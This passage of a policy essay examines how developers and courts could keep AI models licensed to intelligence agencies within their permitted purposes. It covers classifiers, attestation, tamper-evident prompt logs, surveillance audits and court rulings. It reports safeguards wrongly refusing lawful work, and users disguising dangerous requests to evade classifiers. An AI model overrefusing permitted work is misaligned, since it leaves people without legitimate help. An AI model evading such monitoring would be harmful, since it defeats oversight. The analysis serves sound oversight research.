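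Anthropic could do neither of these things with Claude Gov, because it lost access to the model on handing it over to the Pentagon.

Handing over the weights also removes some of the strongest protection. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Fable is more restricted only because of the safeguards around it. An agency that received the weights without those safeguards would get only the limits trained into the model.

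For the agency, though, the June suspension is an argument against hosting. Users lost Fable 5 until 1 July because of an order about foreign nationals, and a military unit that depended on a hosted model could lose it just as suddenly. The agency's prompts would also pass through the developer's systems, where a foreign spy might learn what the agency is looking for.

Attestation is a possible compromise. The agency would run the model on its own classified network, but the weights would decrypt only on machines running the developer's classifiers. An inspector with a security clearance could review the flagged prompts, so the developer would not need to see them. The classifiers would go out of date unless the agency accepted updates, and the Pentagon might still see them as an outside constraint on its operations.

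OpenAI's advantage also remains mostly theoretical. No public record seems to show its safety stack blocking a Pentagon request, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would use the control it has.

### What a computer can check

These designs suggest a simple rule, which is that engineers can bind a model to particular data, roles and places but not to an intention. Here is how each design does against the five routes:

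| Design | New task | Transfer | New data | Reinterpretation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | Open | Closed to new accounts | Closed if labelled honestly | Open | Open |
| Hosted model | Partly closed | Closed to new accounts | Partly closed | Closed while the developer disagrees | Open |
| Narrowing by training | Closed by a one-task model, partly by refusals | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open |
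| Attestation and run licence | Open | Closed to new machines | Closed if the software fixes the sources | Open until renewal | Open |
| Two keys | Closed for locked functions | Closed for locked functions | Closed for locked sources | Closed while the other keyholder disagrees | Open, unless a law requires both keys |

Anthropic's handling of cybersecurity supports the rule. A penetration test, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, involves the same steps as a criminal attack. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and it decided to block penetration-testing requests in Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to trustworthy users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted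 Mythos. Anthropic vets the applicant because it can't reliably tell the intention behind each prompt.

Vetting keeps strangers out but does much less against function creep, because the agency is the vetted customer and its analysts already have the right accounts, machines and documents. An analyst who moves from sorting documents to profiling their authors only has to change the prompts.

Binding to data, roles and places is also harder than the rule implies. Anthropic suspended its models for everyone in June because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An agency knows who its staff are, but a developer can use that knowledge only if the agency shares it and the integrator gives each analyst a separate login. Data labels usually describe where a file came from, not who is in it, so an American's message in a foreign file counts as foreign intelligence. When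 an analyst copies text from a labelled file into a prompt, the label isn't copied with it.

Prompts sometimes reveal intent. OpenAI caught some users it linked to China because their prompts openly described their purpose. Classifiers can also learn finer distinctions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had reduced these blocks by about 85 per cent in testing, mainly by writing more detailed rules about harmless subjects, such as interpreting lab results. This made the classifier better at recognising topics, which is easier than recognising motives. Research that could serve either medicine or weapons stayed blocked whatever the user's reason, and the company warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

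The rule is therefore roughly right, and it supports the same kind of licence terms as the formal analysis of purpose does. Software can enforce much of a ban on outside accounts and unlisted data sources, but not a ban on domestic monitoring that gives no further detail.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

The 0.05 per cent refusal rate was measured on traffic from ordinary customers, who rarely ask about anything close to weapons. Security agencies routinely work on subjects close to the forbidden ones, so their refusal rate would probably be higher.

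Fable 5 shows how much safeguards can reduce a model's performance near the boundary. At launch, its safeguards lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. On the Agents' Last Exam test, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Claude Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards don't necessarily explain the whole gap.

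Anthropic accepted these losses deliberately. It sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so they block some probably harmless requests in order to let fewer harmful ones through. With Fable 5 it aimed to block penetration testing and the development of software exploits, which defence agencies do lawfully. The classifier it added in June also flagged more routine coding.

Anthropic considered open-source intelligence, which in its list includes identifying people, a low-risk use. The company expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction. This is probably the published category closest to profiling protesters, but Anthropic rated it by its value to hackers, not its effect on privacy. A surveillance classifier with a similar safety margin would presumably block a good deal of lawful work on foreign agents.

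These drawbacks can shrink. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The other designs have drawbacks that better classifiers won't reduce. Somebody has to label the data, and analysts have to wait for the second keyholder, even when a foreign agent is about to leave the country.

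Wrongful refusals can also undermine the restriction. If a model keeps refusing analysts' lawful requests, they have a reason to switch to a tool with fewer limits, perhaps an open-weight model that no developer supervises. A developer may therefore prevent more domestic monitoring with a classifier that misses some barred requests than with a stricter one that the agency stops using.

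## What audits of restricted systems have found

Because software can't detect an analyst's intentions, someone also has to check afterwards how people used a restricted system. In the United States, officials, journalists and campaigners have checked how people used a store of intercepted messages, a network of number-plate cameras, and exported weapons.

### Searches for Americans in foreign intelligence

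The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) receives a small part of the material collected under Section 702, the foreign surveillance programme that also picks up Americans' messages. It can search this material without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, sets out the rule for these searches. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and choose terms that bring back little else.

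Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the searches. They don't work for the FBI, and they must report every violation they find to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme's rules each year. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the rule. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practice broke the statute and the Constitution. It also criticised the FBI for not making staff record why they were searching for an American, which the other agencies with access did require.

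The FBI first added a menu of ready-made reasons. The court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI switched to free text in autumn 2021. Meanwhile, auditors kept finding serious violations. FBI staff had searched the data for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The protest searches closely parallel the example of the foreign-intelligence unit, although they didn't involve a language model.

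The FBI's software made violations easy. A batch tool let one person search for thousands of names with a single justification, so one mistake could produce thousands of violations. Its systems also included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, and many people searched that data without meaning to.

In summer 2021 the FBI reversed that default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2022 it added senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures. A 2024 law codified most of these changes. It also required the FBI to get approval before nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit all such searches within 180 days.

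The number of searches fell steeply over this period:

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The last figure comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. The others come from the Inspector General's report.

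The number of improper FBI searches fell. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a brief from a digital rights group, estimated that FBI staff made more than 8,000 improper searches in 2022. From April 2024 to April 2025, auditors checked about 9,089 searches that staff had labelled as being about Americans and found 127 violations, or 1.4 per cent. Of these, 68 broke the search rule itself, including 37 typing errors and 18 searches made without sufficient grounds. Most of the other 59 lacked a required approval.

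PCLOB explains that earlier error rates aren't directly comparable because they came from short samples at 20 to 30 field offices. One person could distort these rates. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the overall error rate was 5.29 per cent, but it would have been 1.61 per cent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

The full audit covers only searches that the user labelled as being about an American. To check the others, the auditors drew a random sample of 498 searches labelled as foreign and found four violations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Including further reviews of individual offices, they found 66 searches for Americans under the wrong label, about 0.6 per cent of those they examined. In 2021 they had found more than 60,000 labelling errors, over 90 per cent of which hid a search for an American. The improvement is large,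 but at a rate of 0.6 per cent, every 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would still include about 600 searches for Americans that escaped the full audit.

### A filter that left no record

In August 2024, while reviewing an FBI field office, the auditors noticed a filter that nobody had treated as a search. After searching for a foreign target's messages, an agent could pick one of the target's contacts from a list and see only the messages involving that person, who might be American. The system had included the filter since 2014 but had never recorded its use. In February 2025 the Justice Department concluded that using the filter counted as a new search. The FBI switched it off, then restored it once the system could log each use and prompt agents for a reason.

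PCLOB considers the privacy risk small because the filtered messages were nearly always among those the agent had already found. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme, replies that without records nobody knows how many such searches there were or whether they were justified. The critics' argument seems stronger. The rule exists to control the step from a foreigner's messages to a particular American's, and an agent takes that step even if the search shows no new messages.

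The court reportedly took a similar view in March 2026, when a judge told agencies to re-engineer their filter tools for this reason. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) relays this from a New York Times report it had not confirmed.

The auditors couldn't have found this problem from the log alone, because the problem was that entries were missing. They found it only because they also visited offices and watched people work.

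### Why the numbers fell

A change in counting explains only a little of the fall. The FBI now counts each search term once, however often staff run it. Just Security puts the 2022 total at around 200,000 under the old method, compared with 119,383 in the table. But the table seems to use the new method throughout, so the change can't explain the fall between rows. The unlogged filter makes the counts incomplete, but it already existed in 2014, so it could explain a fall only if agents used it more as ordinary searches became harder.

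Less use explains much more of the decline. A single investigation of Russian hacking produced most of the 2021 peak, when one user searched huge batches of possible victims' details. The new default then removed many accidental searches. After that, staff had to write justifications and get approval, and they risked discipline for mistakes. Officials told the Inspector General about "audit fatigue" and said that some staff called the penalties "FISA jail". Some officials worry that agents are now missing real threats. The Justice Department has also heard that some staff read the data by hand instead of searching it, which would lower the count without protecting anyone's privacy. Nobody has studied the causes of the decline systematically.

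The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches on Americans* reports that the share of agents' searches that found something fell from about 38 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2025. That share should have risen if agents had simply become more selective. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar people rose from 227 to 839 over the same period. The FBI thinks operational need and greater familiarity with the rules probably explain that rise.

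The error rate is therefore better evidence of compliance than the number of searches. It suggests that compliance improved, at least among searches that the system logged and staff labelled correctly.

Section 702, the programme's legal basis, was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), but existing court orders remain in force. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that these orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Baratta (2026) describes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* a plan to revive the law through the annual defence bill.

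The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026, almost a year before the collection orders expire. The Inspector General recommended that the Justice Department continue these audits whether or not the law required them.

### Number-plate cameras and the reason field

Flock Safety, an American company, runs a network of number-plate cameras for police forces. An officer can search the local cameras or those of thousands of other agencies. The system requires and records a reason for every search, and agencies can audit their own use (Atlanta Community Press Collective, *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement*, 2025). But journalists and campaigners made many of the important discoveries, after obtaining logs through public records requests.

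Illinois bars police from sharing licence-plate data for immigration enforcement, and Flock's policies forbid that use of its cameras, according to the magazine Reason. Police in Danville, Illinois, released a log that included searches by forces across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for the federal government or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, so it asked local officers to run searches, and some did so as an informal favour.

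One small city could expose so much because a search of the whole network also appears in the logs of the other agencies whose cameras it covers. An officer's force can refuse to release its own log, but it can't remove the entry from the other agencies' logs.

Other logs showed searches connected with protests. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate Immigration Protest With AI Camera System* found a search for which police had given "immigration protest" as the reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later collected logs showing that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches over about a year, according to a 404 Media article reposted on Poliverso. These are a small share of the searches on the network, where police ran more than 700,000 in June 2025 alone. But a keyword search of the logs finds only the cases where officers wrote down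 what they were doing, so the real figure could be much higher.

The reason field accepted almost anything. According to the foundation's analysis in Techdirt, more than 80 agencies entered stereotyped terms for Romani people, including slurs, often without mentioning any suspected crime. A supervisor who read even a few of these entries should have noticed the problem.

In August 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State announced that an audit had found Flock had given Customs and Border Protection (CBP) access to the state's license plate data, in violation of state law. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that one police department hadn't known it was sharing data with CBP. Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. The audit only had to establish who had access, which is much easier than establishing why someone ran a search.

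Flock had already introduced a filter in Illinois to flag searches whose stated reason included words such as "immigration" or "abortion". The filter can stop an honest officer who doesn't know the law, but one who does can write "investigation" instead. If entries marked "immigration" then disappear from the logs, auditors can't tell from the logs whether the searches stopped or officers changed their wording. The filter could even make later audits harder, because earlier ones relied largely on officers recording their real reasons.

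Turning off access for outside agencies doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, although it also blocks lawful cooperation on murders and kidnappings.

Flock's newer search tool resembles a language model more closely. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that officers can describe a person in ordinary words, such as "person on skateboard", and that some searches have mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. According to HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*, an agency's own log has fields for the prompt text and for moderation. A reader can compare the prompt with the official reason, which is a better check than reading either alone.

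### Checks on exported weapons

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks what happens to American weapons that companies sell abroad. Before approving a sale, embassy staff may confirm that the buyer exists and placed the order. After delivery, they may visit to see whether the goods arrived. In recent years the department has typically reported a few hundred checks a year, compared with tens of thousands of licence applications. It has typically reported unfavourable results in roughly a fifth to a third of completed checks.

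A result can be unfavourable because somebody diverted the weapons, because the buyer failed to cooperate, or because staff couldn't confirm the order. The department also chooses most cases because they look risky, so the rate of unfavourable results is a poor guide to exports in general. Suppose it approves 30,000 licences, checks the 400 riskiest and finds problems with 100 of them, a failure rate of 25 per cent. If 1 per cent of the unchecked licences have problems, the overall rate is about 1.3 per cent.

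An auditor of a language model would need both risk-based selection, which is a sensible way to find violations, and random samples like the one of 498 FBI searches, which are better for estimating how common violations are.

Blue Lantern mainly checks who has the weapons, not what they do with them. An equivalent inspection of a language model would, like attestation, mostly miss how the client uses it. The programme does have an effective penalty, because the State Department can refuse a licence before the goods leave the country. A developer has similar power before it hands over a model or renews access, but much less in between.

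### What made the audits useful

| | Section 702 searches | Flock searches | Blue Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record covers | Every labelled search for an American, but for years not the filter | Searches of the network, with copies in other agencies' logs | A few hundred selected cases a year |
| Stated purpose | Free text, which a lawyer usually reviews before the search | Free text, often vague | Declared in the licence application |
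| Who checks | Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI | Journalists, campaigners and some state officials | Embassy staff |
| What can follow | A report to the court, retraining, loss of access | Bad publicity, loss of access | Refusal of a licence |

The Section 702 audits are the most thorough, but they took years to change the FBI's behaviour. The auditors saw the problem in about 2016, and the most effective changes came in 2021 and 2022, after repeated criticism from the court. A less independent auditor, or one with nobody to report to, might have achieved very little.

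Penalties for individual FBI staff came later still, in 2023. Those who repeatedly make careless searches can lose access until they retrain, or be moved to another job. The FBI refers anyone it suspects of deliberate misuse for investigation and suspends their access at once. The Inspector General thinks these penalties probably improved compliance but couldn't measure the effect.

When searches need prior approval, a list of refused requests would show what staff had wanted to do and whether the approver ever said no. A log of completed searches omits those requests. Paul Abbate, a former deputy director of the FBI, recalled turning down several sensitive requests, but the FBI doesn't track refusals, so nobody could check which ones.

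### What a language model's log would have to record

An agency could keep a complete list of prompts and still leave an auditor unable to recognise domestic monitoring. "Summarise these files" could refer to anything. To be as useful as the best of these records, a log for the foreign-intelligence unit's model would need at least the following:

- **The person.** Each analyst needs a separate login, and the log should name anyone outside the unit who asked for the work.
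- **The whole conversation.** This means the prompts, the answers and the standing instructions that the integrator wrote. If an analyst first asks for a foreigner's messages and then for only those from one American, the second request needs its own entry, which the FBI's filter lacked.
- **The data.** The log should identify every file or database that the model read and roughly how many people were in it. Otherwise a prompt about 19,000 donors would look like a single harmless request.
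- **The reason.** The analyst should give specific facts and a case number in free text, before seeing the answer.
- **Whether anyone in the data is inside the country.** Software should estimate this independently of the analyst, because a wrong label can remove a search from the audit.
- **Approvals and refusals.** The log should include requests that a supervisor or the model turned down.
- **Changes to the system.** A new data feed, a new group of users or a disabled safeguard may matter more than any single prompt.
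- **Exports.** The log should show when somebody copies an answer into another system or sends it to another agency.

Many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. One instruction could lead an agent to run hundreds of database searches, so the log would have to record each search as well as the instruction.

The agency must also be unable to change the log without detection. One method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing or deleting an old entry would change every fingerprint after it. If an outside body receives the latest fingerprint every day, it can later detect such changes without seeing any prompts. This protects only what the system recorded. Finding a feature that records nothing requires inspecting the software, or a visit like the one that exposed the FBI's filter.

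In a year, the auditors needed to check about 9,000 FBI searches, but a busy agency might send a model a million prompts, too many for anyone to read. If 1,000 of those prompts were barred, an auditor would have to read about 3,000 at random for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. If only 100 were barred, the auditor would have to read about 30,000. Random sampling will therefore usually miss a rare practice, although it can reveal a common one, so the auditor should also read every conversation that involves a new data source or a person inside the country. Another language model could do the first reading if somebody regularly tested how much it missed.

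### Who could read it

A log of intelligence prompts would be extremely sensitive. A leaked Flock log named officers and listed the plates they had searched for, which let readers connect particular cars with suspected crimes, according to another 404 Media article on Poliverso. A prompt log would reveal at least as much, so public records requests, which worked well with Flock, aren't a realistic option.

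The developer's staff could read the log if they had security clearances, and OpenAI says some of its staff do. But they work for a company that wants to keep the contract, and an agency may refuse to show a private company its targets, as Italy's intelligence services did with Paragon. The Justice Department's lawyers already read the FBI's justifications and have no stake in the sale of a model. But they belong to the same executive branch as the agency, which matters if the order to monitor protesters comes from the top of that branch.

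Oversight bodies further from the executive have had trouble keeping their members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified material, but its 2026 report names only one board member, and the board never voted on the report because it lacked a quorum. The FBI's internal audit office has also been short of staff since it opened, and in 2025 the FBI abolished the office's top post and moved the office into another division. An agency or a president can weaken an audit by leaving posts empty or abolishing them, without altering the log.

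Since 2024, the surveillance court has generally had to appoint at least one outside adviser for its annual review of Section 702, and it has often accepted these advisers' arguments. A court could similarly appoint a cleared inspector to read a language model's log. The developer wouldn't need to see the prompts, only the inspector's finding on whether the agency had kept to the licence. That finding would have consequences only if the contract let the developer suspend access when the inspector reported a breach.

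## How courts, regulators and legislatures have enforced purpose limits on states

An inspector's finding that an agency has broken its licence matters only if the contract attaches consequences to it. When a statute sets the limit, a court or regulator can order the agency to stop, regardless of the contract. Several courts and regulators have done so, usually years after the disputed use began, and legislators have sometimes changed the law afterwards.

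### The rules and their exceptions

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the European Union's general principle of purpose limitation. Police forces follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 4 starts from the same principle but lets the police reuse data for another law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises them to and the new use is necessary and proportionate. A legislature can therefore create a new purpose by passing a statute that respects fundamental rights.

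Neither law covers a state's own national security activities, which the EU treaties leave to member states. But in 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a government requires telephone companies to give data to its intelligence agencies.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion in Article 2 for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. According to the preamble, the Act does cover any use of such a system for law enforcement, even a temporary one. If a European foreign-intelligence unit lent its model to the police to profile protesters, the police would have to follow the Act. But the Act probably wouldn't apply if the unit profiled the protesters itself and called the work national security.

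The main American rule is the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without consent unless an exception applies. One of the broadest exceptions covers "routine uses", meaning uses compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies largely define these uses themselves, by publishing a notice and giving the public 30 days to comment.

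The Privacy Act also forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest, unless the records are relevant to authorised law enforcement. The Act generally protects only citizens and permanent residents. It covers only files from which an agency retrieves records by name or another identifier, so it might not cover a store of messages that a language model searches by topic.

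### Europol's unsorted data

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national police forces send it, such as copies of seized phones. Its founding regulation let it process data only about certain groups of people, including suspects, victims and witnesses. Many datasets were so large that nobody had sorted the people in them into these groups (Riehle, 2022, *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*), so Europol was also storing data about people with no known link to a crime.

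The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, began an inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and admonished it in September 2020. Europol took some measures but didn't do everything the regulator had asked, according to the EDPS (2022). On 3 January 2022 the EDPS notified Europol of an order to delete the data of people with no established link to crime. Europol had six months to sort each new dataset and a year to deal with those it already held.

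Europol replied that the order would damage its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Their concern justifies allowing time to sort data, because investigators often can't tell who on a seized server is a suspect until they have analysed it, but it doesn't justify keeping unsorted data indefinitely.

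An amended Europol regulation took effect in June 2022, less than six months after the order and before the EDPS's one-year deadline for Europol's existing data had passed. It gave Europol 18 months to sort data, extendable to three years, and let it keep some of the data it had received earlier. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the retroactive provisions, but in September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether they were valid.

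The European Commission had proposed the new regulation in December 2020, before the order, so legislators weren't simply reacting to it. But the EDPS had admonished Europol three months before the proposal, so those involved knew the law would authorise a practice the regulator had criticised.

### Asylum seekers' fingerprints

Eurodac, an EU database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began operating in 2003 to show which country should handle a person's asylum claim. In 2013 legislators passed rules letting police forces and Europol search it in cases of terrorism and serious crime, starting in July 2015. The police must check other databases first and show that a search is likely to help a specific case.

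The EDPS had objected in 2012 that the Commission hadn't shown why the police needed this access. Its opinion wasn't binding, and no court stopped the change. A 2024 regulation, applicable from June 2026, adds facial images and lowers the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14 to six.

This counts as open expansion under Koops's test, because legislators published and debated each proposal. But the debate did little to protect asylum seekers, who can't vote in the countries concerned and can't refuse to give their fingerprints.

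### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2018 the German state of Hesse passed a law that let its police link their databases and search them together. The police did this thousands of times a year, using software from Palantir. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but hadn't used it. On 16 February 2023 the German Constitutional Court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, the right to decide how others use one's personal data.

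The court's test for new uses of old data works in stages:

1. If the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same interests, it is still within the original purpose. It can generally follow up a lead in the data without further justification.
2. If the purpose is new, the court asks whether the constitution would let the authority collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. The new use must protect something of comparable importance, and the data must offer a specific lead.
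3. Automated analysis needs its own justification, even if the data pass the earlier stages, because it can reveal things about people that no single file contains. The more data and the more open-ended the methods, the stronger the reason has to be. For the most intrusive kinds, the police need facts pointing to an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent future crimes without requiring such a danger. The police databases also contained data on victims and witnesses, who could appear in the results. The court warned in particular about self-learning systems, whose reasoning people may no longer be able to follow.

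Suppose a German foreign-intelligence unit had intercepted messages to detect foreign interference and then wanted to profile a protest organiser who appeared in them. Under this test, a court would ask whether the law would let the unit intercept the organiser's messages for the new purpose, and wouldn't have to determine the analyst's intent. For a peaceful protest, the answer should be no. The unit would then need a separate justification for the analysis, and could not easily defend it by arguing that the model was only reading files the unit already had.

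German law let the people who brought the case challenge the statutes directly. They didn't have to prove that the police had analysed their data, since people rarely learn of secret surveillance.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, which the state could apply only with restrictions until then. Hesse passed a revised law that summer and kept the software. Bavaria passed a law for a similar system in 2024. The ruling made legislators write down when the police may use this kind of analysis and on which data, but it didn't end the practice.

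### Passenger records

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking records to a police unit in each country, which may use them only against terrorism and serious crime. Belgium's law also let its intelligence services use the records to monitor activities within their remit. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law in 2017.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on 21 June 2022, five and a half years after Belgium passed the law. It upheld the directive but held that its list of purposes was complete, so a country can't add intelligence monitoring to it. The court also rejected keeping every passenger's records for five years. After six months, the authorities may keep a passenger's records only if objective evidence connects that passenger to a risk of terrorism or serious crime. The court also barred self-learning AI from automated passenger screening.

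Belgium's Constitutional Court then annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. Other countries were slower, and in March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was still explaining how governments should bring their laws into line with the ruling. EU legislators don't seem to have restored the barred purposes.

The ruling helped because the directive had a closed list of purposes. Licences with such a list are also the easiest to audit. But the ruling left the records with the police, so their use could be disputed again.

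### Tax records and immigration enforcement

American tax returns are confidential under section 6103 of the tax code, but one exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give some information to officials investigating non-tax crimes. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with the immigration agency ICE under this exception. Several IRS officials resigned over the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

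ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS matched most of the successful requests by name and taxpayer number, without checking the addresses ICE supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number resembling a postal code. In the summer of 2025, the IRS sent 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee. These details come from the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

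The tax code's exception for sharing records with investigators requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, and the recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. On 21 November 2025, a federal court in Washington ordered the IRS to stop sharing data with ICE under this exception unless it strictly complied with those requirements. In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts barred ICE and the Department of Homeland Security from using the records they had already received.

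Six days after the Massachusetts order, the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests were incomplete. A few gave the taxpayer's address as "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures had such problems, which could still be more than 2,000 people.

That same month, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in a separate case about the text of the agreement. It held that the tax code probably lets ICE request addresses and nothing else, even on a large scale. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant the exception for this, but the judges refused to add a requirement that the text didn't contain.

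In September the same court upheld the Washington injunction because the IRS had not, in practice, followed the procedure in the code. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had brought the case about the agreement, says ICE could also get an address without naming the investigator responsible or saying why the information was relevant. The judges called the government's complaint about hindering law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

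The tax code's limits held because they depended on facts a judge could check, such as whether ICE had supplied an address and who had received the data. ICE might have obtained many of the addresses lawfully if it had filled in the forms properly and sent the addresses to the right investigators. The government's appeal against the Massachusetts order is undecided. At a hearing in October, judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

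### Whether legislatures undo what courts decide

Critics of surveillance sometimes claim that courts stop a new use of data and legislatures then permit it. If so, a statutory limit would only delay function creep. These five cases give the claim limited support:

| Case | Who intervened, and when | What legislators did | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | Regulator, almost three years after opening its inquiry | Authorised longer storage within six months | Yes, though a regulator gave the order |
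| Eurodac | Nobody with power to stop it | Authorised police searches, then expanded the database | No, because no court had stopped anything |
| Hesse and Hamburg | Constitutional Court, after more than four years in Hesse's case | Hesse passed a narrower law | Partly |
| Passenger records | EU Court of Justice, after five and a half years | Seem not to have restored the barred purposes | No |
| US tax records | Federal courts, within months of the disclosures | Nothing so far | Not yet |

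One case fits the claim, one partly fits it and three don't. The earlier history of Section 702 also counts against the claim, because Congress wrote stricter rules into law after a court criticised the FBI's searches. Legislators can act without a court ruling, as Congress did when it suspended census confidentiality in wartime and the Bundestag did when it banned other uses of toll data.

There are few cases, and the tax dispute is recent enough that Congress could still change its outcome. The court had told Hesse's legislators what a lawful version of their law would need, and they are entitled to write one, so the revised law shouldn't count as a simple defeat for the court.

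Political support may explain more than the sequence of rulings does. Nearly every adult files tax returns or knows someone who does, and 115 members of Congress supported the plaintiffs in court, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus's *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). Asylum seekers and people whose details happen to be on a seized server have far fewer defenders. Protesters are probably somewhere in between, depending on their cause and who is in power.

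Delay caused harm even where the limit survived, because a court can forbid further use of data but can't make officials forget what they have already learned. ICE had the 47,289 addresses before any judge intervened, and Hesse's police had used their software for years before a court ruled on it.

### American bills on AI surveillance

Congress has put few limits on AI surveillance into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires intelligence agency heads to track whether their AI systems are safe, fair and lawful, among other things. It also requires testing standards for widely available models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. An agency could meet both requirements and still use a model to profile protesters if its lawyers considered the profiling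 lawful.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, proposed the AI Guardrails Act. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone inside the country, individually or as part of a group, unless it could state a legal basis specific to that person. The ban would apply wherever the data came from. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) presents the ban as reinforcing existing protections against profiling people solely for exercising their freedom of speech or assembly.

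Valerie Foushee, a House Democrat, proposed a different limit in June. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would deny funds for any AI system used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it. It would also deny funds for surveillance that violates the Privacy Act or the Pentagon's privacy directive as it stood when the law passed. The amendment defines domestic surveillance broadly, to include identifying people and making predictions about groups.

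The two proposals would differ if a Pentagon unit bought phone-location records from a march and used a model to identify regular attendees. Slotkin's wording would clearly forbid this, because the unit would have no individual basis for tracking each marcher. Under Foushee's, the answer would depend largely on whether police need a warrant for location data they can buy, which the Supreme Court hasn't settled. Her text also exempts lawful foreign intelligence, and a unit whose lawyers had decided that the march might be under foreign influence would rely on that exemption.

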